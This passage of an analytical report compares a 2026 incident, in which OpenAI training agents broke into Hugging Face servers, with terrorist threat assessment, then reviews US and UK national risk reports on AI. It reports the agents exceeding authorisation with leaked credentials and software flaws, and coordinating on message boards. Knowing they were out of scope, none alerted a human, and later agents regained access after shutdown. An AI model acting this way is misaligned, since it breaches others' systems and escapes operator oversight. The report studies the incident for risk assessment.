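The agents' technical capability was high. They found software flaws unknown to the software's makers, and they gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines within 13 hours of first running a command on a Hugging Face server. But their judgement was poor. They spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, never found a general way to fool the scorer, and did not improve their scores. Their capability was also narrow compared with that of a group such as ISIS, which has held territory and killed people.

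### Whether the agents had intent

Intelligence agencies infer a terrorist group's intent from its propaganda and recruitment. The METR and Redwood researchers had more direct evidence in the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem. They asked an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts. It classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

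Wijk and colleagues therefore judge that the agents mainly wanted to understand how they were being scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead names the search for solutions as a primary driver. The difference matters to engineers who want to prevent a repeat, but it matters little for a threat assessment. On both accounts, the agents were pursuing a better score and did not aim to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) similarly quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

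Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns seldom changed what agents did. In one exception, an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, then dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. Some agents also saw what was happening on the board and declined to take part. None of the agents alerted a human, and only three to six seem to have considered it.

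An assessor could reasonably conclude that the agents' pursuit of their goal was not intent in the sense that applies to terrorists. If pursuing a goal were enough, a chess program would have intent too. Al-Qa'ida has continued to want to attack the United States even after many of its plots failed. The agents had no grievance against Hugging Face, and one of the leading coordinators seemed to lose interest when a search of the company's systems turned up no link to the test. Without the impossible tasks, the attack might not have happened. American law also supports this conclusion, because its definition of terrorism requires a political motive.

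The opposite answer depends on separating intention from motive. A student who breaks into a school to read tomorrow's exam paper intends the break-in, even if he wishes the school no harm. Schneier compares the attack to the Morris worm, which disabled thousands of computers after Robert Morris, a graduate student, released it as an experiment in 1988. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to show that he meant to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to cause damage. By that standard, agents that knowingly used other people's credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers did something very close to an intentional act.

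Morris, however, was a person, whereas OpenAI's agents entered those servers without anyone at the company intending it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. The steps of the attack look deliberate, but no human decided on any of them.

Analysts use intent to predict whether an attacker will find another way when a defence blocks the first, and how much damage the attacker will try to do. The agents responded to obstacles much as determined human attackers would, so an analyst who treated them as a hazard, like a flood, would underestimate their chance of getting through. But they did not seek damage for its own sake, so assuming malice like al-Qa'ida's would lead the analyst to overestimate the harm from a typical break-in. Purpose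 and hostility therefore need separate scores, and the agents score high on purpose and close to zero on hostility.

The lack of hostility is only somewhat reassuring. According to the classifier, 66 of the 100 agents had an interest in credentials or shared infrastructure beyond what their tasks required, as the thesis of instrumental convergence would predict. An agent that wanted a power company's computers for an unrelated task could cause a blackout unintentionally.

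The evidence on motive also has weaknesses. The researchers had no time to check the classifications closely. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which The Decoder says METR wants such investigations to establish. This may be the most important question about intent for a national assessment.

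### Resources, access and persistence

Terrorists have to raise money and hide it. The agents used computing power that OpenAI paid for, and each had a fixed budget. They also stole some access to other people's accounts and machines, but the models themselves ran on OpenAI's computers. The agents had large resources as long as OpenAI kept supplying them, but little of their own.

Border officials can deny a foreign plotter access to the target country, but the agents already had access because they started inside an American company. They reached Hugging Face over the internet, with the help of credentials that its users had accidentally made public.

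Persistence is harder to judge. A single agent ran for hours or days, but later agents could use what earlier ones had learned. OpenAI erased the agents' message board on 6 July, and new agents had built another by 8 July. On 19 July, agents from a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems.

Training can also preserve a habit after every agent with that habit has stopped running. OpenAI found that agents had probed their surroundings without permission increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the main model, partly because doing so sometimes earned them a reward.

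The attack was one of several unauthorised actions that came to light in 2026. In May, OpenAI agents on an unrelated training task used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. In June, other OpenAI agents took administrator control of a software service inside the company. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, so the behaviour is probably not limited to one model.

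But OpenAI could end this group, which no government has managed to do with al-Qa'ida. Within six days of connecting its agents to the attack, the company had stopped all training and use of the main model and other models derived from it.

### Where the comparison with terrorists helps and where it fails

Counterterrorism analysts look for networks as well as dangerous individuals, and AI developers need to do the same. The group of agents achieved results that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, so testing agents one at a time would have understated the danger. Cox's objection to the standard risk formula, that attackers respond to defences, also applies here. When OpenAI closed one route to the internet in early July, agents found another within days. The comparison is also a reminder to governments that a serious attack can happen without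 a state or criminal gang behind it.

The comparison with terrorist groups fails on control. OpenAI could read the agents' private reasoning and switch them all off, because they were its own product on its own machines. No intelligence agency can do that to every member of al-Qa'ida. Because OpenAI is an American company, the agents also fail the first criterion for designation as a foreign terrorist organisation, and they have no funds to freeze. Regulators can instead inspect the company or order it to stop, since it is subject to American law. They would lose that power if the developer were abroad. Schneier expects that the same attack by a Chinese model would have caused an international crisis.

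The agents also made no political demands, so a government cannot negotiate with them over a grievance. It also has little reason to expect threats of punishment to deter them. Changing their training or tasks might work better, and a successful change could alter thousands of copies at once, though a flaw could spread the same way.

The agents' capability can also change far more quickly than a terrorist group's. A group usually needs years to train operatives and master new weapons, and analysts can watch for signs of this. An AI developer can replace a model with a much more capable one overnight. OpenAI expects that many other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, will soon match those used in the attack. An assessment of the July agents is therefore a poor guide to the next ones, unlike a year-old assessment of al-Qa'ida, which is usually still fairly reliable.

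### The accident and the insider

A safety engineer might see the attack as an industrial accident. Many accidents are preceded by warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several before this attack and failed to act on others. An assessor who took this view would ask little about motive and would instead measure how many times per thousand runs agents exceed their permissions, how many safeguards have to fail before outsiders are harmed, and how long the operator takes to notice and respond.

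OpenAI did badly on the last measure. It stopped the test 23 days after the June alert. It detected the activity that led it to discover the attack eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It already used such monitoring for other work but not for these tests.

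The accident comparison is weak because agents, unlike a leaking pipe, can search for a second way out. Engineers often estimate the chance of a disaster by multiplying the failure rates of separate barriers. If three barriers each fail one time in a hundred, independently, all three fail together one time in a million. That estimate is unreliable when agents look for weaknesses in all three barriers and tell each other what they find, because the failures are then no longer independent.

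Companies also worry about insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it. This comparison fits the attack best, because the agents were doing work OpenAI had given them, on its systems, when they began to exceed their permissions. An assessor would list what each agent could reach, check whether it needed that access, and measure how it behaved when its task was frustrating and a forbidden shortcut was available. These tests are easier to run on AI agents than on employees, because a company can repeat the same test on the same model thousands of times. OpenAI has begun running them. In early experiments, the instructions and software it gives customers cut the agents' tendency to break into systems by a factor of more than 100, although no outsider seems to have confirmed the figure.

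Ordinary defences against insiders depend on most colleagues being loyal and some reporting what they see. Neither condition held on the message board. An assessor would therefore also need to measure how agents behave in groups, including how many join in once others have started and whether any tell a human.

### What follows for a state's survival

The attack did not come close to ending a state. It did not affect the independence, constitution or population of the United States, and it did little damage even for a cyberattack.

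OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. The agents acted outside human direction for about two weeks, but it is not clear that control was hard to regain, because OpenAI shut them down within days of understanding what was happening. The delay came mostly from staff not noticing the activity or not grasping its significance. Loss of control on a scale that endangered a state would require agents that could withstand a determined attempt to stop them. The attack provides little evidence about whether such agents are possible, because many of the July agents stopped for unknown reasons and the rest lost access when Hugging Face revoked it.

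They would also need to reach something a country cannot do without. The July agents showed that they could break into a well-run technology company, and similar skills might work against a power grid or a military network. But to bring down a state, the agents would then have to cause lasting damage to enough systems at once, and faster than people could repair it. The attack tested none of this, so it is much stronger evidence that agents can get into important systems than that they can bring down a country.

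Confusion about who is responsible for an attack may lead to disaster more directly. For four days after announcing the attack, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had carried it out, and OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the agents were its own. If agents had entered a nuclear-armed state's military networks during a crisis, its leaders might have had to decide within hours whether a rival had attacked them.

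## The US Annual Threat Assessment of 2026

US intelligence agencies published the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment nearly four months before the attack on Hugging Face. In it, they assessed al-Qa'ida and ISIS by their size, intent and capability, but described AI in much vaguer terms. The journalist Ken Klippenstein has since cited the agencies' restraint about AI as a reason to doubt warnings of an AI apocalypse.

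### How the agencies produce it

Congress requires the assessment, an annual report on worldwide threats to national security, under Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies, and its National Intelligence Council prepares the report with all of them and the wider government. ODNI released the 2026 edition on 18 March, the day that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

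The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment used information available by 14 March. It focused on the coming year but included some threats where early attention might prevent something worse. The top concerns were organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction; AI was not among them. Gabbard told senators that the structure followed the priorities of President Trump's National Security Strategy, so a subject's place in the document reflects policy as well as danger.

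Words such as "probably" have fixed meanings in the assessment. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) assigns a range of probabilities to each term analysts may use to express likelihood.

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
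| Likely; probable or probably | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain or almost certainly; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The agencies write that China "probably" will keep working towards unification with Taiwan short of war, meaning that the chance is between 55 and 80 per cent. "Almost certainly", the term they use for foreign hackers continuing their attacks, means at least 95 per cent. Analysts separately rate their confidence in a judgement by how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are, and the directive forbids them to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

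The scale works badly for threats to a state's survival because it has no terms for probabilities below 1 per cent. Between 1816 and 1945, the average state had roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of disappearing each year, so even in that period an analyst would have had no standard term for a typical country's annual risk. The scale also doesn't distinguish a chance of 1 in 500 from a chance of 1 in 500,000, although a government should respond to them very differently.

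The directive partly compensates for this. It requires analysts to consider alternative possibilities, particularly when unlikely events could have very large effects, and tells them not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

### What the agencies wrote about AI

The section on AI takes up about one of the document's 34 pages, and much of it is about competition. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls AI a defining technology of the century and thinks the United States benefits from leading in it. China is the most capable competitor and aims to take the lead by 2030, using its large talent pool, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships. The agencies also want the United States to be able to design and make advanced chips at home, since the largest AI models depend on them and only a few regions produce them.

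According to the assessment, armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and streamline decisions. The agencies regard this as a significant shift in warfare, and expect that AI could also help design weapons, affect both attack and defence in cyber operations, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. Their analysts can also use AI to make sense of very large datasets.

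Only two sentences in the section are about control. In the first, the agencies write that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". In the second, after listing military and intelligence uses, they call for careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before these applications are widely deployed. They do not explain what might happen if control failed. In a passage introducing both AI and quantum computing, they write that the new risks need serious analysis from the outset, but they don't include that analysis in the document.

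Elsewhere in the assessment, the agencies are more specific about other dangers.

| Subject | Likelihood | Scenario | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cyberattacks if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan | "Probably" | Disruption of American transport | "Significant but recoverable" |
| Escalation of the war in Ukraine | None given | Direct conflict between Russia and NATO | "An existential threat to the Homeland" |
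| A quantum computer that can break current encryption | None given | Exposure of financial, medical and government data | "Far-reaching" |
| AI | None given | None given | None given |

The agencies used the word "existential" without estimating a probability, and described the effects of a quantum computer that no country has yet built. They did not call AI existential or describe the effects of AI systems that do not yet exist. The AI section lists cyber operations and weapons design among AI's possible uses, but the pages on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI.

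In her opening statement to senators (ODNI, 2026), Gabbard said that AI "will likely accelerate" threats in cyberspace, and gave the example of an August 2025 extortion campaign in which attackers used an AI tool against governments, health and emergency services, and religious institutions. She also wanted humans to stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Here she described the machines themselves as a possible threat, which the written assessment comes close to doing but does not. However, she described no scenario, and "may" is not one of the directive's terms for likelihood.

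### How the treatment changed from 2024

The 2024 assessment (ODNI, 2024) had no separate section on AI, but it was more definite about the harm AI could do. It discussed AI under disruptive technology and listed widespread deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons among the possible unintended consequences. It reported that Russia was making deepfakes and developing the ability to fool experts with them. It also judged that governments were "likely" to use new technologies, including generative AI, to repress their critics abroad over the next several years. That judgement specified a harm, a period and a likelihood, all of which are missing from the 2026 section.

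In 2025, US intelligence agencies again mentioned Russian deepfakes but not their purpose or consequences, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies were more concerned about Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones, and about China's national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

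Defense One found that AI was far more prominent in the 2026 assessment than in either earlier edition. The agencies treated it more as a factor shaping the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups than as a separate danger. But they wrote hardly anything about its use in disinformation or election interference, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at length in their 2024 testimony. At that hearing, for example, then-CIA director William Burns described AI-generated videos meant to inspire lone attackers.

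The agencies are unlikely to have dropped the subject because the problem had gone away. The day before they published the assessment, the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". Defense One instead points out that the Republican party and the Trump administration had spent two years dismantling efforts to counter misinformation. The omission shows that a danger can disappear from the assessment while other governments still consider it serious. The directive forbids politics from shaping the assessment, and this evidence does not prove that it did.

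### Klippenstein's argument

In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, Klippenstein (2026) argues that almost everybody in the AI debate has something to sell. Companies that warn of catastrophe might benefit from licensing rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Prominent critics of those warnings, such as the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, favour open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the same rules would hurt the businesses that offer them. Klippenstein recommends listening instead to the intelligence agencies, which, in his reading, think that AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there".

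He quotes three passages from the assessment: the two on control, and a remark in the foreword that AI and quantum computing should have a significant impact on national security. He presents these as everything eighteen agencies say about the dangers of AI, and summarizes the omissions as "No human extinction, no superintelligence, no machine uprising."

For further support, he turns to the Homeland Threat Assessment, a separate yearly report by the Department of Homeland Security. It lists five problems involving AI:

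- disinformation, deepfakes and election interference
- cyber operations and financial crime
- radicalisation by violent extremists
- the spread of chemical and biological knowledge
- attacks on AI systems' own safety controls and training data

Klippenstein points out that virtually all of these threats existed before AI. Propaganda is centuries old, and officials were already worried about biological weapons in the 1990s. He cites RAND research in support. He accepts that the problems deserve concern but does not think they amount to the end of the world.

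Klippenstein's point about motives is a good one. The agencies do not sell AI models, and if they are biased, it is probably towards exaggeration, since a frightening threat helps to justify a budget. He describes them as "far from immune to threat inflation". Their restraint is therefore more informative than restraint from a company with a product to protect.

The word "magnifies" fits most of what the agencies wrote about AI, but not the two passages on control. Those passages are about machines acting without human direction, a threat that did not exist before AI. The word is an even worse fit for Gabbard's testimony about machines that act autonomously against American interests.

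A tolerable threat can also become intolerable when it is magnified. Armies bombed cities long before 1945, and nuclear weapons could be described as magnifying that threat, but they also made it possible to destroy a country within hours. To show that AI is not an existential threat, Klippenstein would have to show that the magnification has a limit, which a list of older threats cannot do.

### How much the silence proves

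Klippenstein infers from the agencies' silence about a catastrophe that they do not expect one, and concludes from this that the public should not expect one either. The first inference has at least four possible weaknesses.

The assessment mainly covers the next twelve months, so an analyst could think that AI will be a grave danger in the 2030s and still leave it out. But the agencies often look further ahead. They project that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they discuss China's ambitions for 2049. They could have made a similar exception for AI, so the one-year horizon only partly explains the omission.

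The agencies' remit may explain more of it. According to the foreword, intelligence provides early warning of changes in adversaries' intent and capabilities. An AI system built by an American company and acting on nobody's orders is not an adversary in the usual sense, and its developer knows much more about it than the CIA does. But the agencies also cover migration and Ebola outbreaks, which don't require an adversary.

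The published text is only the unclassified version, and the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. That information might include a fuller warning about AI, but outsiders cannot check, and the same could be said of any threat the public version omits.

The cut-off date is a bigger problem for Klippenstein. The analysts could not have considered anything that happened after 14 March, including the July attack on Hugging Face, the first known attack of its kind. He published his article two months after that attack, but relied on a six-month-old assessment and a Homeland Threat Assessment that was nearly two years old.

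Even so, the agencies could have warned of a possible loss of control over AI in a single sentence, and they did not. They had a section on AI, were directed to consider unlikely events with very large effects, and had enough freedom to call another danger existential. If many of their analysts had considered a loss of control plausible, it would be somewhat surprising that the assessment did not mention it.

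A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how much the agencies' silence should count. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 per cent belief that the agencies privately regard AI as a threat to the country's survival, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they would publish that view if they held it. Their silence should then lower the reader's belief to about 7 per cent (0.1 × 0.7, divided by 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9). If the chance of publication were 80 per cent, the belief should fall to about 2 per cent. Klippenstein's argument depends on something like the 80 per cent figure, but the limits of the assessment make 30 per cent more realistic.

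The second step, inferring what is true from what the agencies believe, is even weaker. On terrorism, readers can follow how lost leaders and failed plots support the judgement that al-Qa'ida has declined. On AI, the agencies published no reasoning that would let readers check whether the agencies are calm about it or whether they are right to be.

### What officials said later in 2026

On 30 June the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, told a technology conference in Washington that emerging technologies were changing geopolitics and conflict, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh, a Vietnamese newspaper that drew on AFP and Reuters reports. His reported remarks were mostly about power and competition. He accused rivals of trying to steal American advances, urged the United States to move quickly, and described how the CIA was reorganising around cybersecurity to protect critical infrastructure.

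The government's actions that month are better evidence of official concern. On 12 June it made Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had lifted those controls by 30 June. OpenAI also agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Officials seldom treat commercial software this way. However, the controls on Anthropic were brief and restricted who could use the models, which suggests officials worried more about misuse by foreigners than about the models escaping control.

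On 1 September, International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) reported a blunter warning from the House Intelligence Committee that a "failure of imagination" about AI and other emerging technologies could lead to a disaster akin to 9/11. The phrase recalls the official inquiry into those attacks, which blamed the government for failing to imagine them. If the committee is right, a lack of warnings from the agencies is little reassurance. But a disaster like 9/11 would fall well short of an existential threat, because those attacks left the independence and constitution of the United States intact.

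The Homeland Threat Assessment has added little since 2024. In January 2026, *Leaked Doc*, by the journalist Klippenstein, reported that a leaked draft of the new edition concentrated on domestic terrorism. The New Republic's *DHS Report Shows Trump Thinks You Are Biggest Threat to America* noted that the Department of Homeland Security had not yet made the draft public. In September, Klippenstein still described the September 2024 edition as the most recent.

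By October the government had begun to call AI "super intelligence", and a new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, was leading a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. His public comments were close to Klippenstein's position. In an interview after the group's first meeting, he said that cybersecurity risks were not new but that AI "amplifies" them (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). He was concerned about attacks on water, electricity and defence systems, and about espionage by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He proposed strengthening those systems and staying ahead of rivals.

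Clayton's interview supports Klippenstein more strongly than the March assessment does, because Clayton spoke after the attack on Hugging Face and his group has superintelligence in its title. But he was speaking on television and had a policy to defend. An official who wants the United States to win a race has a reason to emphasise the dangers of losing it more than the dangers of taking part in it. Neither he nor Ratcliffe offered a probability or a scenario for the end of the state, and their remarks do not replace a formal assessment of superintelligence.

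The agencies may soon find it harder to leave the question out. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research. They may be mistaken, but if the next assessment appears in March 2027, as the last two appeared in March, its one-year horizon will include that possibility.

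## The UK's National Security Risk Assessment

The British government publishes a list of dangers, the National Risk Register, and gives each one a score for likelihood and another for harm, so outsiders can see how it ranks a flood against a terrorist attack. The American assessment describes most dangers in words instead. The British scores come from a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The latest edition of the register, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. It replaced the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), published in January 2025.

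The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a lasting condition that wears down security or feeds other risks. It assesses AI in a document separate from the National Security Risk Assessment, and that document gives no probabilities.

### From a danger to a score

Officials first identify risks by consulting government departments, scientists, industry and outside experts. Each risk is assigned to a department, which must assess it. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), which has the fuller account of the method, says that officials aim for a representative set of risks rather than a list of every danger. This lets planners prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity.

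The department then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk once highly unlikely variations have been discounted. Under older internal guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. Every risk gets such a scenario so that officials do not compare the best case for one danger with the worst case for another.

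Officials then score impact on a scale from 1 (minor) through limited, moderate and significant to 5 (catastrophic). They consider harm in seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), they base the score on the most severe of these consequences.

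Likelihood is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once during the assessment period. That period is five years for accidents and natural events, and two years for malicious risks, which can change much faster. The last two columns below convert the government's bands into yearly chances, assuming the chance is the same every year.

| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, accidents and natural events | Yearly chance, malicious risks |
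|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% | More than 5.6% | More than 13.4% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Less than 0.04% | Less than 0.1% |

The top likelihood band starts at only 25 per cent because everything in the NSRA is fairly unlikely. The use of two assessment periods weakens the UK government's claim that a single scale allows like-for-like comparison. A cyber attack with a likelihood score of 3 is about two and a half times as likely in any one year as a storm at the same point in that band.

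For a malicious risk, analysts assess the attacker's intent, the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine all three into one percentage. The first two terms in RAND's formula are made up of the same factors, so Cox's objection applies here too.

Panels of outside experts challenge the department's work, and officials plot the scores on a matrix with five rows and five columns.

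The British scale is more useful than the American one for rare events, because the lowest American term starts at 1 per cent. Before 1945, the average state had a roughly 2.5 per cent chance of disappearing over five years, which would score 3 on the British scale. But the British scale also groups very small probabilities together, giving a chance of 1 in 1,000 over five years the same score as 1 in a million.

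### How a pandemic gets its score

A pandemic is among the most serious risks on the register, and its scenario is unusually detailed. In it, up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office expected the emergency stage to last at least nine months, with about 1.34 million people needing hospital treatment and up to 840,000 dying. In a population of about 67 million, those figures imply that 4 per cent of the people who fall ill need hospital treatment and 2.5 per cent die.

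The UK government now puts the chance of a pandemic on this scale at 5 to 25 per cent over five years, which scores 4. It rates the impact as catastrophic, which scores 5. The pandemic is therefore one cell from the worst corner of the matrix.

The scenario would still not be an existential threat to the United Kingdom, because it kills about one person in 80 and leaves the country's independence and constitution intact. Yet it already has the highest possible impact score, so a disease that killed the entire population would score no higher. The impact scale was built to help emergency planners, who hardly need to distinguish between the two events because either would overwhelm them. Anyone assessing whether a state would survive does need to distinguish between them.

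The seven kinds of harm do not include the end of the state. The closest is security, which covers the police, armed forces, borders and criminal justice. The register includes a conventional attack on the British mainland, but its entry on nuclear miscalculation concerns a conflict that does not involve the UK or its allies. The government says it leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version. The register is therefore a poor guide to what officials regard as the greatest danger to the country's existence, whether or not it involves AI.

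### Why AI has no score

The UK government distinguishes chronic risks from acute ones, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks also include climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. Officials did not score them because, according to the analysis, they are systemic and enduring, which makes assessments based on probability less effective. Officials instead reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risks might affect each other.

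The four pages on AI focus on the most capable general-purpose models. They cover the risks of biased decisions, convincing disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, and attackers corrupting the data that models learn from. Automation could also put people out of work and reduce income tax revenue. In the short term, easier access to AI, particularly to models that anyone can download, could help less sophisticated attackers. The government's longer-term uncertainties are how many jobs will disappear and whether countries will enter an arms race that makes international agreement harder.

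The most serious dangers appear in a diagram that connects AI to other risks. It links AI to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, because advanced AI "may be used to design bioweapons", and to increasingly sophisticated cyber attacks. The government mentions that AI may develop faster than safety measures, but the entry does not include a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system or discuss whether AI could end the state.

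AI can still affect the scores indirectly. Under the current rules, the department responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI interact with it and make it worse. If AI made a cyber attack on the health service more likely, the likelihood score for that attack should rise. The American agencies similarly treat AI mostly as something that changes the threats from other sources.

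This arrangement suits the misuse of AI, where the eventual emergency is a cyber attack or an outbreak that already has its own entry, but it suits a loss of control much less well. The July attack on Hugging Face met the government's definition of an acute risk because it was a discrete event that needed an emergency response. A larger attack of the same kind would fit the definition even better.

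The government could list AI in both categories by keeping it among the chronic risks and adding an acute scenario in which an AI system escapes human control. It already treats changes in cyber security threats as a chronic risk and individual cyber attacks as acute ones, and it does the same for terrorism. The 2025 register had no loss-of-control scenario among its 89 risks. The 2026 edition has 95 risks. The additions that the UK government describes in its guide include a widespread digital failure, disruption to data infrastructure, a cyber attack on water supplies and interference in democracy, but not a loss of control over AI.

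If advanced AI were entered as an acute risk, officials would have to classify the event as malicious or accidental. They would assess a malicious event over the next two years by judging the attacker's intent, and an accident over the next five years using data and models. Neither procedure fits the July agents well, because they acted with a purpose but almost no hostility.

### The two-year horizon and the 1-in-100,000 floor

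*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) argues that the British method rules out extreme AI scenarios almost by definition. It says the NSRA excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Both claims seem to come partly from a 2021 House of Lords report, and the government has since revised its method.

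The first claim is now only half right, because the two-year period applies only to malicious risks. The period has also changed before. The UK government's 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* used a five-year period for both accidents and deliberate attacks.

The second claim, that the assessment has a likelihood floor of 1 in 100,000, is harder to settle. Neither the 2025 register nor the 2026 guide gives that figure when explaining likelihood, and the lowest band on the scale has no lower limit. The government may have dropped the floor or kept it in classified guidance. Until someone confirms that the floor still applies, the claim is best treated as a report about an earlier version of the method.

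Even if the floor still exists, it probably excludes less than Mengesha and colleagues suggest. The floor of 1 in 100,000 a year is about 0.005 per cent over five years, a fortieth of the upper limit of the lowest band. If a department put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 over five years, its estimate would be 20 times the floor, and some forecasts are much higher.

The reasonable worst-case scenario is likely a bigger obstacle, because officials discount "highly unlikely" variations before scoring. The public method doesn't define that phrase numerically. An official who considers a loss of control far-fetched can leave it out of the scenario, and the matrix won't show the omission. The older guidance made this more likely by asking for datasets or historical precedent, since no AI system has ever ended a state. The same guidance would have made nuclear weapons difficult to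 assess in 1944.

Officials exclude extremes for good reason. If they planned for the worst imaginable version of every danger, they would spend enormous sums on events that will almost certainly never happen, and hospitals could no longer use the scenarios to decide how many beds they need. Excluding extremes works well where experts broadly agree on what is plausible, as they do about river flooding. Experts disagree about what is plausible for AI, so the AI scenario depends heavily on which experts a department consults.

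### The influenza plan and other criticisms

The best-known failure of the British method concerned pandemics, a risk that officials had ranked correctly. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an influenza pandemic was at the top of the register from 2008 to 2020. The government assumed that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with plans for other airborne diseases. This assumption was reasonable, and it was partly right because COVID-19 also spread quickly between people at close quarters. But people without symptoms could pass on COVID-19, and the preparations did not allow for this.

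The UK's Covid-19 inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It blamed the risk assessment for relying too heavily on one scenario and for paying too little attention to prevention, to how risks combine, and to vulnerable people. A better estimate of probability would not have helped, because officials already knew that a pandemic was likely and would be terrible. They were wrong about what it would be like, and a single AI scenario could mislead them in the same way. A department that prepared for criminals using AI to attack a bank would learn little about how to stop an AI system that nobody was directing.

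Other reviewers had already raised similar concerns. In *The flawed promise of National Security Risk Assessment* (2018), the political scientist David Blagden drew nine lessons from British practice and doubted that the method was a sound basis for national strategy. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee objected to the process's secrecy and its neglect of unlikely but very damaging events. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* (2023), which grew out of a review the Cabinet Office commissioned in January 2021, recommended that the government consider a wider range of scenarios and pay closer attention to how one failure leads to another. In Rowe's *UK risk register digest*, the resilience writer Robert Hall criticised the 2023 register for omitting chronic risks and covering cascading failures in too little depth.

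The UK government has accepted much of this. Its *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first edition to draw directly on the classified assessment, which partly answered the complaint about secrecy. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* followed two years later and includes maps of how risks affect each other. On pandemics, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that officials now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. The government has also held the largest pandemic exercise in UK history.

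The UK government has been slower to move beyond single scenarios. In January 2025 it gave "multiple and varied scenarios" as an example of how it would improve its assessments. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office was still reviewing how to include them. It expects to apply the results from 2027, six years after the government commissioned the Academy's review. For AI, using multiple scenarios may be the most useful of the planned changes, because it would let a department examine an extreme case without having to claim that the case is the most plausible.

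### AI Scenarios 2030

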